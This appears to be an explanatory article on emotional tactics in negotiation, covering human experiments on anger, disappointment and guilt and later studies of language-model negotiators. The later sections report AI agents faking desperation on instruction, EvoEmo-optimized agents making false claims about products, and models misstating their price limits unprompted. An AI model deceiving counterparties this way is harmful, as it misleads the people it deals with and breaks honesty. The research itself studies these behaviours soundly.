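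The program made every seller the same offers, which were worth 110 points to the seller in the first round and rose to 285 by the sixth, when the experimenter stopped the bargaining. After rounds 1, 3 and 5, the seller read a note in which the buyer said what he would offer next. For one group the first note began "This offer makes me really angry", for another it began "I am happy with this offer", and for the third it mentioned no feeling. The buyer always made the offer he had announced. Sellers also learned that the buyer did not know they could read his notes.

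| Emotion in the buyer's notes | Seller's average demand | Points conceded from round 1 to round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 490 | 210 |
| None | 540 | 173 |
| Happiness | 553 | 122 |

Expressing anger gained the buyer 37 points more than a neutral note, and expressing happiness gained him 51 points less. The emotional sentences caused these differences, since the offers were identical and the groups were random. The figures leave out ten sellers who reached agreement early, but including them did not change the pattern.

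Sellers who faced an angry buyer conceded more, even though they reported more anger themselves and liked him less. Van Kleef had considered the opposite prediction, that anger is contagious and would make sellers concede less.

In his explanation, sellers treat anger as a sign of a tough limit, or reservation price. They infer that a buyer who is angry about the current terms probably can't go much further, so they have to give way to save the deal. A happy buyer seems to have room to spare. A second experiment, with 103 students, tested this by varying how quickly the buyer conceded and having the sellers guess his limits on a scale from 1 (lenient) to 15 (tough).

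| Buyer's concessions | Guessed limit: angry buyer | Guessed limit: happy buyer | Seller conceded: angry buyer | Seller conceded: happy buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8.98 | 7.17 | 240 | 73 |
| Moderate | 8.38 | 8.06 | 219 | 146 |
| Large | 7.50 | 7.38 | 208 | 166 |

When the buyer conceded little, sellers thought he had a tougher limit if he was angry, and they conceded more than three times as much. When he conceded a lot, a deal was likely whatever his mood, and the remaining difference between moods could be due to chance. So sellers seem to use emotion as evidence when they can learn little from the offers.

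Within the small-concession group, the guessed limits statistically accounted for about 40 per cent of the effect of emotion. This supports the explanation, but sellers made their guesses after the sixth round, so some may have conceded first, for another reason, and then decided the buyer must have been tough. There was also no neutral group this time, so part of the gap may exist because sellers conceded less to buyers who seemed happy than they would have to neutral ones.

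### Overheard anger and anger sent on purpose

The buyer in these two experiments supposedly didn't know that the seller was reading his notes, so he had no reason to fake feelings in them. In an ordinary negotiation, a negotiator knows that the other side may show anger to influence him. The third experiment, with 77 students, compared the two situations. Sellers read the same private notes as before, but the buyer also sent them messages that he knew they would see. The table shows their average demands.

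| | Private notes angry | Private notes happy |
|---|---|---|
| Messages happy | 465 | 541 |
| Messages angry | 532 | 522 |

Sellers demanded the least from a buyer who was privately angry but sent cheerful messages. They demanded almost as much from a buyer who was angry both privately and in messages (532) as from one who was cheerful in both (541). Openly expressing anger therefore gained the buyer very little here, even when the seller had evidence that the anger was real.

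Van Kleef attributes this to fear. Sellers who received angry messages reported more fear, and frightened people may pay less attention to other information, such as the private notes. He also considered whether sellers had dismissed the angry messages as a tactic. That would explain why they stood firm against a buyer who was happy in private, but not why they conceded less to openly angry buyers than to those who hid their anger. Mixed signals may instead have unsettled the sellers. The Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* describes experiments in which people conceded more to emotionally inconsistent counterparts because they felt they lacked control. But the buyer who was privately happy and openly angry was just as inconsistent and got no such concessions. Each group had only about 17 people, so the result needs to be replicated before any of these explanations deserves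 much confidence.

### A counterparty with somewhere else to go

Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, argued that open anger can win concessions, but only from people with poor alternatives. In their first study, participants read a scenario about a negotiator who was either angry or not. In the second, pairs negotiated face to face after the experimenters had advised one person in each pair to show either anger or no emotion. In both studies, people with poor alternatives conceded more to anger. In the second study, the angry negotiators also seemed tougher, which helped to explain what they gained.

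An employer's anger can convince a job candidate that he won't pay more, but she has a reason to concede only if she has no better offer. Suppose she believes he would pay up to £46,000, and his anger persuades her that he will stop at £42,000. If she has no other offer, she lowers her demand. If another firm has offered her £45,000, she takes that job, and the employer loses someone he would have paid more to hire.

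The face-to-face study had no script, so the negotiators who showed anger may also have bargained harder. The scenario study avoids this problem, but its participants only imagined the negotiation.

### Anger that nobody feels

Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, found that faking anger in a face-to-face negotiation made the counterparty demand more. The negotiators used "surface acting", which means showing anger without feeling it. The researchers proposed that faked anger raises demands by reducing trust. Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool* quotes them as saying that faked anger has different effects from both genuine anger and showing no emotion.

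If the counterparty thinks the negotiator's anger is real, he infers that she has a tough limit. A counterparty who realizes it is faked learns that she is willing to deceive him, and perhaps also that she still has room to concede. Distrust and the belief that she can concede more both predict higher demands, so higher demands alone do not show which is responsible.

It is less clear why the instructed anger in Sinaceur and Tiedens's study worked. *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* (Hideg and van Kleef, 2017) distinguishes surface acting from "deep acting", in which people change their feelings as well as their expression, so the display is genuine. It also cites evidence that people can reliably spot an inauthentic display. Some of Sinaceur and Tiedens's negotiators may have made themselves angry. According to the British Psychological Society, Sinaceur and Tiedens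 warned that expressing an emotion can make a person feel it. Their result also depended on the counterparty having poor alternatives, which may be another difference between the two studies.

The buyer's anger in the 2004 experiments was invented, yet participants rated the buyer as very angry, an average of 5.8 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. False anger can evidently win concessions if the counterparty believes it. Typed statements leave out the face and voice, which might reveal the pretense if the acting is bad.

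People also judge false emotions by what the speaker stood to gain. In *So You Want Me to Believe You're Happy or Angry?* (Ye, Lelieveld and colleagues, 2023), participants were more likely to give a bonus to opponents who felt angry but claimed to be happy than to opponents who felt happy but claimed to be angry. The opponents who faked anger had tried to use it to win concessions, while those who hid their anger had given up a possible way to win them.

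### Later negotiations and different norms

People dislike angry opponents, so they might retaliate at the next opportunity. Van Kleef and De Dreu (2010) tested this in *Longer-term consequences of anger expression in negotiation* by having 74 students negotiate twice. In the first negotiation, the buyer sent either angry or neutral messages. In the second, about computer parts, the buyer was always neutral, but half of the participants believed the buyer was the same person as before.

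| Partner in the second negotiation | Average demand after anger | Average demand after no emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 32.1 | 38.3 |
| Different person | 36.2 | 36.2 |

Participants, who could demand up to 50 points, asked for less from a buyer who had been angry with them before, but not when they thought they had a new partner. They assumed that the angry buyer had tougher limits, and this belief statistically accounted for their lower demands. They also had a worse opinion of him but did not punish him.

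However, participants had to negotiate with whomever the experimenter gave them, while in practice somebody who has a bad impression of a negotiator may choose another one. Nothing revealed to them that the anger was false, either, whereas the responders in Boles and colleagues' experiment, who did punish their partners, had discovered a lie. In a second experiment, van Kleef and De Dreu found that an apology repaired some of the damage to the angry negotiator's image. But when bargaining, participants who cared about fair outcomes for both sides responded to the apology cooperatively, while those who were mainly out for themselves responded competitively.

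Anger can also fail because people think it is inappropriate. ScienceBlog reports experiments by Adam and colleagues in which Asian and Asian American participants made smaller concessions to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one. When the experimenters said that anger was acceptable in the study, these participants conceded more to the angry opponent. Telling European Americans that anger was unacceptable made them less likely to concede. Beliefs about whether anger is appropriate can therefore explain at least part of the difference between the groups.

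Rice Business' *When Is Anger Persuasive, And When Is It Just Off-Putting?* describes work by Adam and Brett, who found that some anger won more than none but that too much caused problems. The basic finding that anger can win concessions has reappeared in typed negotiations, scenarios and face-to-face bargaining, and some of the evidence comes from outside van Kleef's group. But anger works only when it seems real and acceptable and the counterparty wants the deal badly enough to give something up for it.

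### Disappointment, worry and guilt

Van Kleef, de Dreu and Manstead (2006), in *Supplication and appeasement in conflict and negotiation*, used the phone negotiation to test whether a plea of need invites pity or exploitation. In their first experiment, with 84 students, the buyer's private notes expressed disappointment, worry, guilt, regret or no emotion. Lower demands in the last round mean the seller conceded more to the buyer.

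| Emotion in the buyer's notes | Seller's demand in round 6 | Difference from no emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | 422 | −70 |
| Disappointment | 435 | −57 |
| None | 492 | 0 |
| Regret | 527 | +35 |
| Guilt | 573 | +81 |

Sellers conceded more to buyers who showed disappointment or worry and less to those who showed guilt or regret, even though they liked the guilty and regretful buyers better. Van Kleef and colleagues argue that a disappointed buyer seems to have received too little, so the seller wants to help, while a guilty buyer seems to have taken too much, so the seller expects them to make amends.

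The original note expressing guilt said that the buyer felt guilty "for not having conceded more", which sellers could have read as a promise to concede. A follow-up experiment with another 84 students removed these words, and the result hardly changed. In the last round, sellers demanded 536 points from a buyer who said only that he felt guilty and 430 from one who expressed no emotion. They also expected larger concessions from the guilty buyer, as the explanation predicts.

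The neutral groups in these two experiments ended 62 points apart, even though they faced the same offers and read notes with no emotion. That gap is about as large as the effects of worry and disappointment. It doesn't undermine the comparisons within each experiment, because van Kleef and colleagues assigned the notes at random. But the first experiment had only about 15 people per group, so the exact effect of a plea, in points, remains uncertain.

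### Whether the listener trusts the speaker

Sellers need to believe that a buyer's disappointment is real before they will sympathise. In the next experiment, 154 students first filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted other people. The more trusting half then demanded an average of 510 points from a disappointed buyer and 586 from a guilty one. The less trusting half demanded almost the same from both, 531 and 537. The less trusting students were also more likely to say they had ignored the information about the buyer.

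People who trust others may also differ in other ways, such as being kinder, so the last experiment, with 94 students, varied what participants thought of the buyer. They all took a fake personality test and then saw results that described the buyer as cooperative or competitive. Sellers who thought he was cooperative ended at 393 points if he was disappointed, 472 if he showed no emotion and 553 if he felt guilty. Those who thought he was competitive ended between 439 and 449 whatever he felt.

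This shows that the same plea works for some speakers and not others. Trust is a plausible reason, since sellers rated the cooperative buyer as more trustworthy. But the label may also have changed how much they wanted to help him. People may refuse to help a competitive person even if they believe he is disappointed.

A disappointed buyer may also win concessions either because sellers pity him and think he deserves more or because, like an angry buyer, he seems likely to walk away. These explanations are difficult to separate. Sellers in the 2006 experiments answered questions about their own goals and suspicions, but not about the buyer's reservation price. Later work by Lelieveld and colleagues, described by the British Psychological Society, gives some support to the pity explanation. Participants' guilt was related to how generously they treated disappointed people, but not to how they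 treated angry ones. Disappointment was also less effective on people who were dealing with somebody from a rival university or bargaining on behalf of a group. Guilt of this kind depends on feeling an obligation to the other person, which weakens when he is an outsider or when others have a stronger claim.

None of these buyers said that he had no other supplier. The worried buyer came closest, because he may have feared losing the deal, in which case a greedy seller should have stood firm. Sellers conceded instead. But they could only guess what he was worried about, and they might have reacted differently if he had told them that he had no other supplier.

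### Little power and no power

In other experiments, the rules of the game make one side weak, and everybody knows exactly how weak it is. In a modified ultimatum game, Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) varied how much a recipient could destroy by rejecting an offer. Offers fell as power shifted towards the person dividing the money, but rose again when the recipient had no power at all.

An example shows why a selfish proposer should do something different. Suppose he divides $10, and a rejection destroys a fraction *d* of both shares. This is the ordinary ultimatum game when *d* = 1, and the recipient's answer has no effect on the payoffs when *d* = 0. Assume the recipient accepts an offer of $5 and always rejects an offer of $2.

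An offer of $5 leaves the proposer with $5. If he offers $2 and the recipient rejects it, he keeps 8(1 − *d*) dollars, because the rejection destroys a fraction *d* of the $8 he claimed. At full power (*d* = 1), the low offer leaves him with nothing, so he offers $5. If a rejection destroys only a tenth, he keeps $7.20 and the recipient keeps $1.80, so he does better with the low offer even though he knows she will reject it. The low offer is better for him whenever *d* is below 3/8. At *d* = 0, a rejection takes nothing from him, so a proposer who cares only about money should offer nothing.

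Fear of rejection can therefore explain why offers fall as the recipient loses power, but not why they rise when she has none. Handgraaf and colleagues found that proposers felt responsible for a powerless recipient and no longer saw her as an opponent who might cause trouble. A recipient with a little power may do worst because she can't do enough damage to frighten the proposer, but can do enough that he still thinks of the exchange as a contest.

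Anger should also be less effective when a rejection would barely hurt the proposer, because he then has little reason to appease the angry person. In *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining*, van Dijk, van Kleef and colleagues (2008) studied when anger helps and when it backfires by varying the consequences of a rejection in ultimatum games. As in Sinaceur and Tiedens's finding about alternatives, whether anger is a threat worth acting on depends on what the listener stands to lose.

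The recipients in Handgraaf and colleagues' experiments did not foresee that powerlessness would help them. They preferred more power to less and expected it to bring them more money, especially when the alternative was to have none. People who reason this way would be unlikely to plead powerlessness as a tactic. If someone did, the proposer would have to decide whether to believe her, which proposers in the experiments did not have to do because the rules were announced.

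## Language models told to fake desperation

A language model will plead weakness when instructed to, so an experimenter can measure how the plea affects its payoff. In an early experiment of this kind, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 bargain with each other and told one of them to beg. The abstract of their paper, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, reports that pretending to be desperate raised a model's payoff by 20 per cent.

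### Three games on one platform

Bianchi and colleagues built NegotiationArena, an open-source platform on which two language models bargain in words. It has three games.

| Game | First player has | Second player has | Goal | Longest game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exchange | 25 X and 5 Y | 5 X and 25 Y | Maximize total resources | 8 rounds |
| Multi-turn ultimatum | $100 | Nothing | Negotiate a split | 8 rounds |
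| Buying and selling | An item that cost 40 | 100 in cash, and a limit of 60 for the item | Highest price (seller) or lowest price (buyer) | 10 rounds |

In the resource exchange game, an X is worth as much as a Y, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. GPT-4 still sometimes offered ten X for three Y to "diversify", which would lose it seven units.

The ultimatum game allows counteroffers, and either player can accept the other's proposal. If they never agree, both get nothing. In the buying and selling game, only the seller knows the cost and only the buyer knows the most it will pay. A price of 50 splits the surplus of 20 equally.

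At every turn, a model fills in labelled fields for its name, resources, goal, private reasoning, answer, message and proposed trade. The platform removes the reasoning before passing the turn to the other player. A begging player can therefore plan its act in private, and a researcher can read the plan afterwards.

In the persona experiment, the first player was always an unmodified GPT-4. The second was either another unmodified GPT-4 or one with a persona prompt, and each pairing played each game 80 times. The desperate player's prompt in the ultimatum game was "You must fake being desperate. Supplicate and beg to get more dollars." The cunning player's prompt described it as "cunning and sly" and instructed it to humiliate and insult its opponent. Each game was a one-off, so the opponent could not retaliate in a later round.

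In theory, pleading desperation should not win concessions from a selfish opponent. In the ultimatum game, the plea does not even reveal what the second player would get without a deal, because both players already know it is nothing.

### What begging and insults earned

Bianchi and colleagues report that the personas raised the second player's average payoff and win rate, though not both in every game. In the buying and selling game, buyers already won every time without a persona, so only their payoff could improve. The change was most striking in the ultimatum game, where second players without a persona never got more than half of the money, while those with desperate or cunning personas often did.

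The 20 per cent gain probably comes from the ultimatum game, although the abstract does not specify which game it refers to. Unmodified players averaged about $49 in that game, so a 20 per cent gain would be almost $10. In the buying and selling game, GPT-4 buyers already paid an average of only 41 across sellers, and they could hardly have gained another 20 per cent unless sellers had sold below cost. In the resource exchange game, GPT-4 gained an average of 1.38 units as the second player, so a 20 per cent gain would be about a quarter of a unit.

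The cunning player won 82 per cent of its decided ultimatum games, yet its average payoff was about $49, the same as the unmodified player's. It often got a large share but sometimes provoked a breakdown in which both players got nothing.

The two measures can differ this much because the win rate leaves out ties. An even split is a tie, and so is a failed negotiation, since both players end with the same amount. The average payoff includes every game and counts a failure as zero. The invented figures below show how 80 games could produce results like those of Bianchi and colleagues.

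| Result for the second player | Unmodified | Cunning |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 0 games | 41 games at $70 |
| Even split | 72 games at $50 | 14 games at $50 |
| Less than half | 8 games at $40 | 9 games at $40 |
| No deal | 0 games | 16 games at $0 |
| Win rate without ties | 0% | 82% |
| Average over completed deals | $49 | $61 |
| Average over all games | $49 | $49 |
| First player's average over all games | $51 | $31 |

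The cunning player's win rate is 41 out of 50, because the rate excludes the 30 ties among its 80 games. It earns $12 more per completed deal, but the 16 failed negotiations cancel that gain. The first player is $20 worse off. In this example, the cunning player's insults destroy a fifth of the money.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test of negotiating agents, separates the same two quantities. When failure pays nothing, a player's expected payoff equals its chance of a deal multiplied by its average gain from a deal. For the cunning player in the table, that is 0.8 × $61.40, or about $49. A tactic that raises the average gain from a deal from $49 to $61.40 therefore increases the expected payoff only if it ruins fewer than one negotiation in five.

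### What else the prompt changed

Adding the persona prompt caused the higher payoffs, since everything else about the two players was the same. The first player may have responded to the begging, but the prompt may also have changed what the second player demanded.

Sample replies from the ultimatum game show the difference in demands. In its private reasoning, an unmodified second player called an offer of half the money "very generous" and favoured accepting it. A cunning player offered the same split mocked it, demanded at least $70 and eventually got $65. The insults may have helped, but the player could not have got $65 if it had accepted $50 straight away.

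The prompts add to the problem by giving the players different goals. In the ultimatum game, the standard prompt told the player only to negotiate a split, whereas the persona prompts told it to get more dollars or to get more than its opponent. A fairer comparison would give the unmodified player the persona's goal without the begging or the insults.

Other experiments also found that a personality prompt affects how much the prompted agent itself concedes. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) simulated a dispute over a refund. Agents prompted to be highly agreeable had given up more than 40 per cent of their initial claim by the final turns, while those prompted to be highly neurotic stayed below 10 per cent for most of the conversation. If a desperate persona makes a model act neurotically, the model may hold out longer as well as sound more distressed.

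Emotional tactics can also include false factual claims. *EvoEmo* (2025) used optimization to find emotional strategies that raised an agent's payoff in price negotiations. Some of the resulting sellers threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and some made false claims about the product's condition or the demand for it. A buyer who pays more to a seller making such claims may be responding to the false information rather than the emotion.

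### Anchoring as a rival explanation

Anchoring is the tendency for a first number to pull later judgements towards it. Bianchi and colleagues tested for it in 100 buying and selling games between unmodified GPT-4 players. The seller's cost was drawn from 20 to 40 and the buyer's limit from 60 to 80. The seller's opening price and the final price had a rank correlation of 0.716, where 1 would mean a higher opening price always came with a higher final price.

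This correlation alone cannot explain the effect of the personas, because the seller opened the bidding and was unmodified in the persona experiment. Anchoring could account for the buyer's gain only if the buyer's counteroffers also influenced the price. Bianchi and colleagues also found that new offers were strongly correlated with the midpoint of the previous two, which suggests that counteroffers did influence the price and that GPT-4 tended to split the difference.

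Suppose the seller opens at 66, the buyer counters with 42, and each new offer is halfway between the last two. The next offers are 54, 48, 51 and 49.5, and the price settles at 50. If a buyer with a desperate persona counters with 36 instead, the offers run 51, 43.5, 47.25 and so on, and settle at 46. The buyer saves 4 by starting 6 lower, even though the seller follows the same rule and ignores the plea.

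The evidence for anchoring is also weak because nobody assigned the opening prices at random. A seller with a high cost has reason to open high and to refuse a low final price, which alone would produce some correlation between the two prices. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, reran the game on newer models and tried to correct for this by expressing both prices as shares of the surplus. They found correlations of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But both shares are calculated from the same cost and limit, so they can be correlated even when the underlying prices are unrelated. Opening prices also clustered at 50 and other multiples of five regardless of the seller's cost.

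Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, reached a similar conclusion about negotiations over several issues. Agents given information about what the counterparty valued described those preferences accurately in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued. Anchoring is therefore a serious rival explanation for the gains from begging, although no experiment has yet measured how much of those gains anchoring accounts for.

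### How to test the plea by itself

A scripted version would hold the second player's proposals fixed and change only its messages. This is fairly easy in NegotiationArena, which keeps the message and the proposed trade in separate fields and saves each game so that researchers can edit and rerun it. They could take a turn in which a begging player asks for $65, replace the plea with a neutral sentence, and compare the first player's replies.

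They could also attach pleas to the modest demands of an unmodified player. Testing high and modest demands, each with and without pleas, would let them measure the effects of pleas and demand size separately and see whether begging matters more when the demand is high.

In another experiment, Bianchi and colleagues had the second player in a three-turn ultimatum game propose every possible split of ten units, with 20 trials for each, and recorded whether the first player accepted. GPT-4 accepted less often as its share fell. A demand for $70 out of $100 can therefore fail without any insult, so the cunning player's failed negotiations do not prove that rudeness caused them to fail.

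TERMS-Bench already has much of what a scripted test would need. Zhang and colleagues' agents bargain with a simulated counterpart that has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The simulator sets the tone of the counterpart's message separately from its price, and the tone never changes a price already chosen. In some versions, however, the hidden stance influences both the tone and the prices, so an experimenter would have to assign the tone at random to isolate the effect of a plea.

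### Aggressive faces

Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Kiss up, Kick down*, used pictures to separate a persona's effect on the player from its effect on the counterparty. They generated 5,185 images of fantasy characters and had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku rate how aggressive each one looked, from 1 to 7. The ratings agreed closely with those of human judges. Each model then played four rounds of an ultimatum game with one of the images as its own appearance.

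In the first experiment, a scripted opponent accepted every proposal and, on its own turns, offered an even split in the first two rounds and a quarter of the money in the last two. For each extra point of aggressiveness in the model's own image, GPT-4o's demands rose by $0.86 and Claude 3 Haiku's by $1.66. The script was the same for every image, so these increases came entirely from the persona's effect on the player who had it.

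In the second experiment, two copies of the same model played each other, and each had both images. The table shows how much GPT-4o proposed to keep.

| GPT-4o's own image | Opponent's image: least aggressive | Opponent's image: most aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Least aggressive | $57.11 | $51.77 |
| Most aggressive | $68.90 | $63.77 |

GPT-4o asked for about $5 less when its opponent's image looked most aggressive than when it looked least aggressive. It asked for about $12 more when its own image looked most aggressive than when it looked least aggressive. Across all the images, each additional point of aggressiveness in its own image raised its demand by $1.62, and each additional point in the opponent's lowered it by $0.61. If personas described in words work the same way, most of the benefit of acting tough comes from asking for more, and less from the opponent backing down.

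GPT-4o also accepted lower offers from aggressive-looking opponents. This is weaker evidence, because Sun and colleagues measured the lowest offer a player accepted during the game, and aggressive opponents tended to make lower offers, so there were more low offers to accept. The figures for GPT-4o's own proposals have a similar but milder problem. They are averaged over all rounds, and a player may have adjusted to an opponent's earlier low offers. First-round proposals alone would show the effect of the picture more clearly.

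Claude 3 Haiku's proposals depended on its own image and did not vary significantly with the opponent's. After a rejection, though, its next proposal was slightly lower if the opponent looked aggressive, and it too accepted lower offers from such opponents. So a display of strength that works on one model may have almost no effect on another.

### Desperate buyers and desperate sellers

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, tested a desperate persona in a wider range of matches. They ran 1,737 negotiations among six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using NegotiationArena's buying and selling game with a seller's cost of 40 and a buyer's limit of 60. Each player had one of seven personas, including a control with no assigned personality. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below. Unlike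 Bianchi and colleagues, they included draws in the total when calculating win rates.

| Persona | Seller's win rate | Seller's average price | Buyer's win rate | Buyer's average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33% | 47.54 | 48% | 50.99 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.50 | 61% | 46.74 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.08 | 62% | 47.04 |
| Competitive | 65% | 55.96 | 63% | 46.38 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.57 | 55% | 49.04 |
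| Altruistic | 15% | 43.63 | 44% | 52.33 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.88 | 42% | 52.39 |

Desperate buyers paid 4.25 less than buyers with no persona, and they ended in a draw less often (3 per cent of games against 8 per cent). This supports the earlier finding that begging helps a buyer. However, competitive buyers, whose persona called for pressure, paid almost exactly the same as desperate ones. Pity and pressure could happen to have equal effects, but a simpler possibility is that both personas led buyers to make lower counteroffers. Under the splitting rule above, a first counteroffer about 6.4 lower would produce the whole difference of 4.25.

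Sellers gained less from faking desperation. They won 44 per cent of their games instead of 33 per cent, but their average price did not change. To win more often at the same average price, they must have won by smaller margins or lost by larger ones. A seller who cares about money therefore gained nothing from the higher win rate.

The prompt may partly explain the poor result. In the game that Jeon and colleagues reproduce, the desperate player is the seller, but its prompt tells it to beg "to lower the ZUP you have to spend" (ZUP is the game's invented currency), which is an instruction for a buyer. If other desperate sellers received the same wording, the experiment underestimates what a seller could gain from a suitable plea.

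That game also shows a persona combining a plea with a high demand. The seller opened at 80, twice its cost, and wrote in its private reasoning that this would leave room for apparent concessions. The buyer had a competitive persona. It wrote privately that the emotional appeal looked like a tactic, and offered 40. The seller later said that 50 was its lowest price and that it would default on its loans below that, though its actual floor was 40. In its reasoning, the buyer then took the seller's emotional state as evidence that 50 was the real limit, and it accepted.

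So the plea may have worked as a claim about the seller's reservation price, much as anger did in van Kleef's experiments with people. The buyer's written reasoning does not mention sympathy. But one game cannot show how often this happens, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its decision. The seller had also come down from 80 to 50, which could have persuaded the buyer without the plea.

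### Evidence from 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the begging experiment on current models. Ríos and colleagues reran all three NegotiationArena games with models available in late 2025, but without the desperate and cunning personas. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a paper on adapting to opponents in repeated negotiation, includes both personas among its agents' prompts. It rewords them for sellers, so that the desperate seller begs "to sell for more ZUP". This corrects the kind of mismatch found in Jeon and colleagues' sample game.

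In *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), the closest large experiment from 2026, two agents negotiated the prices of 350 real products, and each agent was assigned either an emotion or none. The experiment used five older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In half of the conditions the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so even ideal negotiators would have reached a deal only half of the time.

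The last column of the table is the deal rate multiplied by the average discount, a rough estimate of the discount a buyer could expect from each negotiation it entered.

| Buyer's emotion | Deal rate | Average discount when there was a deal | Expected discount per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
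| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fearful buyers got twice the usual discount when they made a deal, but they made so few deals that their expected discount was less than half that of buyers with no emotion. Sad buyers did about as badly. These results do not contradict those for desperate buyers, because a sad or fearful agent need not beg, and the prompts told it to show the emotion but did not tell it to use the emotion to win concessions.

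Anger often helped the scripted buyers in experiments with people, but it hurt the language-model buyers. The angry buyers rejected the deal in 87 per cent of their negotiations, and this effect on their own decisions far outweighed any effect on the seller. Sellers cut their prices about twice as fast per round for angry buyers as for buyers with no emotion. But the angry buyers' negotiations lasted only about 6 turns on average, compared with 11 for buyers with no emotion, so the faster rate may partly reflect large early cuts.

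The prompts for this experiment also contained bargaining advice. The anger prompt, for example, told the agent to respond firmly and resist aggressive requests for discounts, which is odd advice for a buyer. Luca and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with prompts that named the emotion but gave no advice. Angry buyers still made a deal in fewer than 2 per cent of negotiations, whatever the seller's emotion, so the word "anger" was evidently enough to make these models refuse.

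A market with real goods gives some indication of how a newer model handles a plea. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for them. One participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. While buying a folding bicycle, this agent, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, complained of the holes in its boots and offered $55 against an asking price of $75. The seller's agent proposed $65, and they agreed. This is the midpoint between the offer and the asking price, so the sad story may not have affected the result.

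Aggressive instructions had a similarly doubtful effect in the same market. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for the asking price, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect from the instructions. Participants chose their own instructions, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, but it again suggests that the difference came from the prices named rather than the manner of bargaining.

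## Language models that misstate their price limits

The models in the previous section begged or blustered because a prompt told them to, but models also misstate their position without such instructions. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) gave pairs of language models private price limits, let them message each other freely, and had another model grade their honesty. Agents that knew the other side's limit regularly made misleading claims about their own, but they got the smaller share of the surplus.

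### Simultaneous offers over six rounds

A buyer and a seller bargain over one of ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice or a bar of soap. Each has a reservation price, which is also the price at which it can trade on the open market if the bargaining fails. In each round, both agents name a price and write a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two. If six rounds pass without a trade, both get nothing.

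If the buyer's reservation price is *v*<sub>B</sub>, the seller's is *v*<sub>S</sub> and the final price is *p*, the buyer gains *v*<sub>B</sub> − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *v*<sub>S</sub>. They split the surplus equally if the price is (*v*<sub>B</sub> + *v*<sub>S</sub>)/2.

In one sale of rice between two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, the buyer's limit was $2.58 and the seller's was $2.08, so a price of $2.33 would have split the surplus equally. The buyer opened at $2.30 and the seller at $2.65. The seller called $2.65 "the market rate", although it could get only $2.08 on the market. In the second round the buyer bid $2.45, the seller asked for $2.42, and they traded at $2.435. The seller gained 35.5 cents, or 71 per cent of the surplus, and the buyer gained 14.5 cents.

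For each trial, the experimenters drew new limits from two adjacent ranges. For rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always worthwhile. Every agent was told its own limit. In the four information conditions, the experimenters also told the counterparty's limit to both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither. An agent that was not told this limit was told the range it came from. Each model ran eight trials per good in each condition, for a total of 320. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, and each bargained only with a copy of itself.

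### What theory predicts when limits are private

The condition in which neither agent knows the other's limit comes from a 1983 model by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, which has the same pricing rule but only one round. Both sides have a reason to misstate their limits, because a seller who asks for more or a buyer who offers less gets a better price if the trade still goes through.

If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12, so bids are spread evenly from 1/12 to 3/4. When a seller with cost *c* raises her asking price *s* slightly, she gains half the increase if the bid is above *s*, but loses the trade and its profit of *s* − *c* if the bid is exactly *s*. These effects balance when (3/4 − *s*)/2 = *s* − *c*, so she asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. They trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at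 least 1/4. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the pair obtains 84 per cent of the possible gains on average.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that better rules cannot fully solve this problem. If the two ranges overlap, so that a trade may or may not be worthwhile, no procedure can at once guarantee every worthwhile trade, give both sides a reason to report their limits truthfully, leave neither side worse off for taking part, and work without outside money.

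The ranges of buyers' and sellers' price limits in *Used Car Salesbots?* do not overlap, so the theorem does not apply, and the models' deal rates of 97.5 to 100 per cent do not contradict it. Any buyer and seller of rice, for example, could agree on $2.10 without revealing anything. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) used overlapping ranges, which made a worthwhile deal impossible in about 35 per cent of cases. It cites the theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest agents missed some gains.

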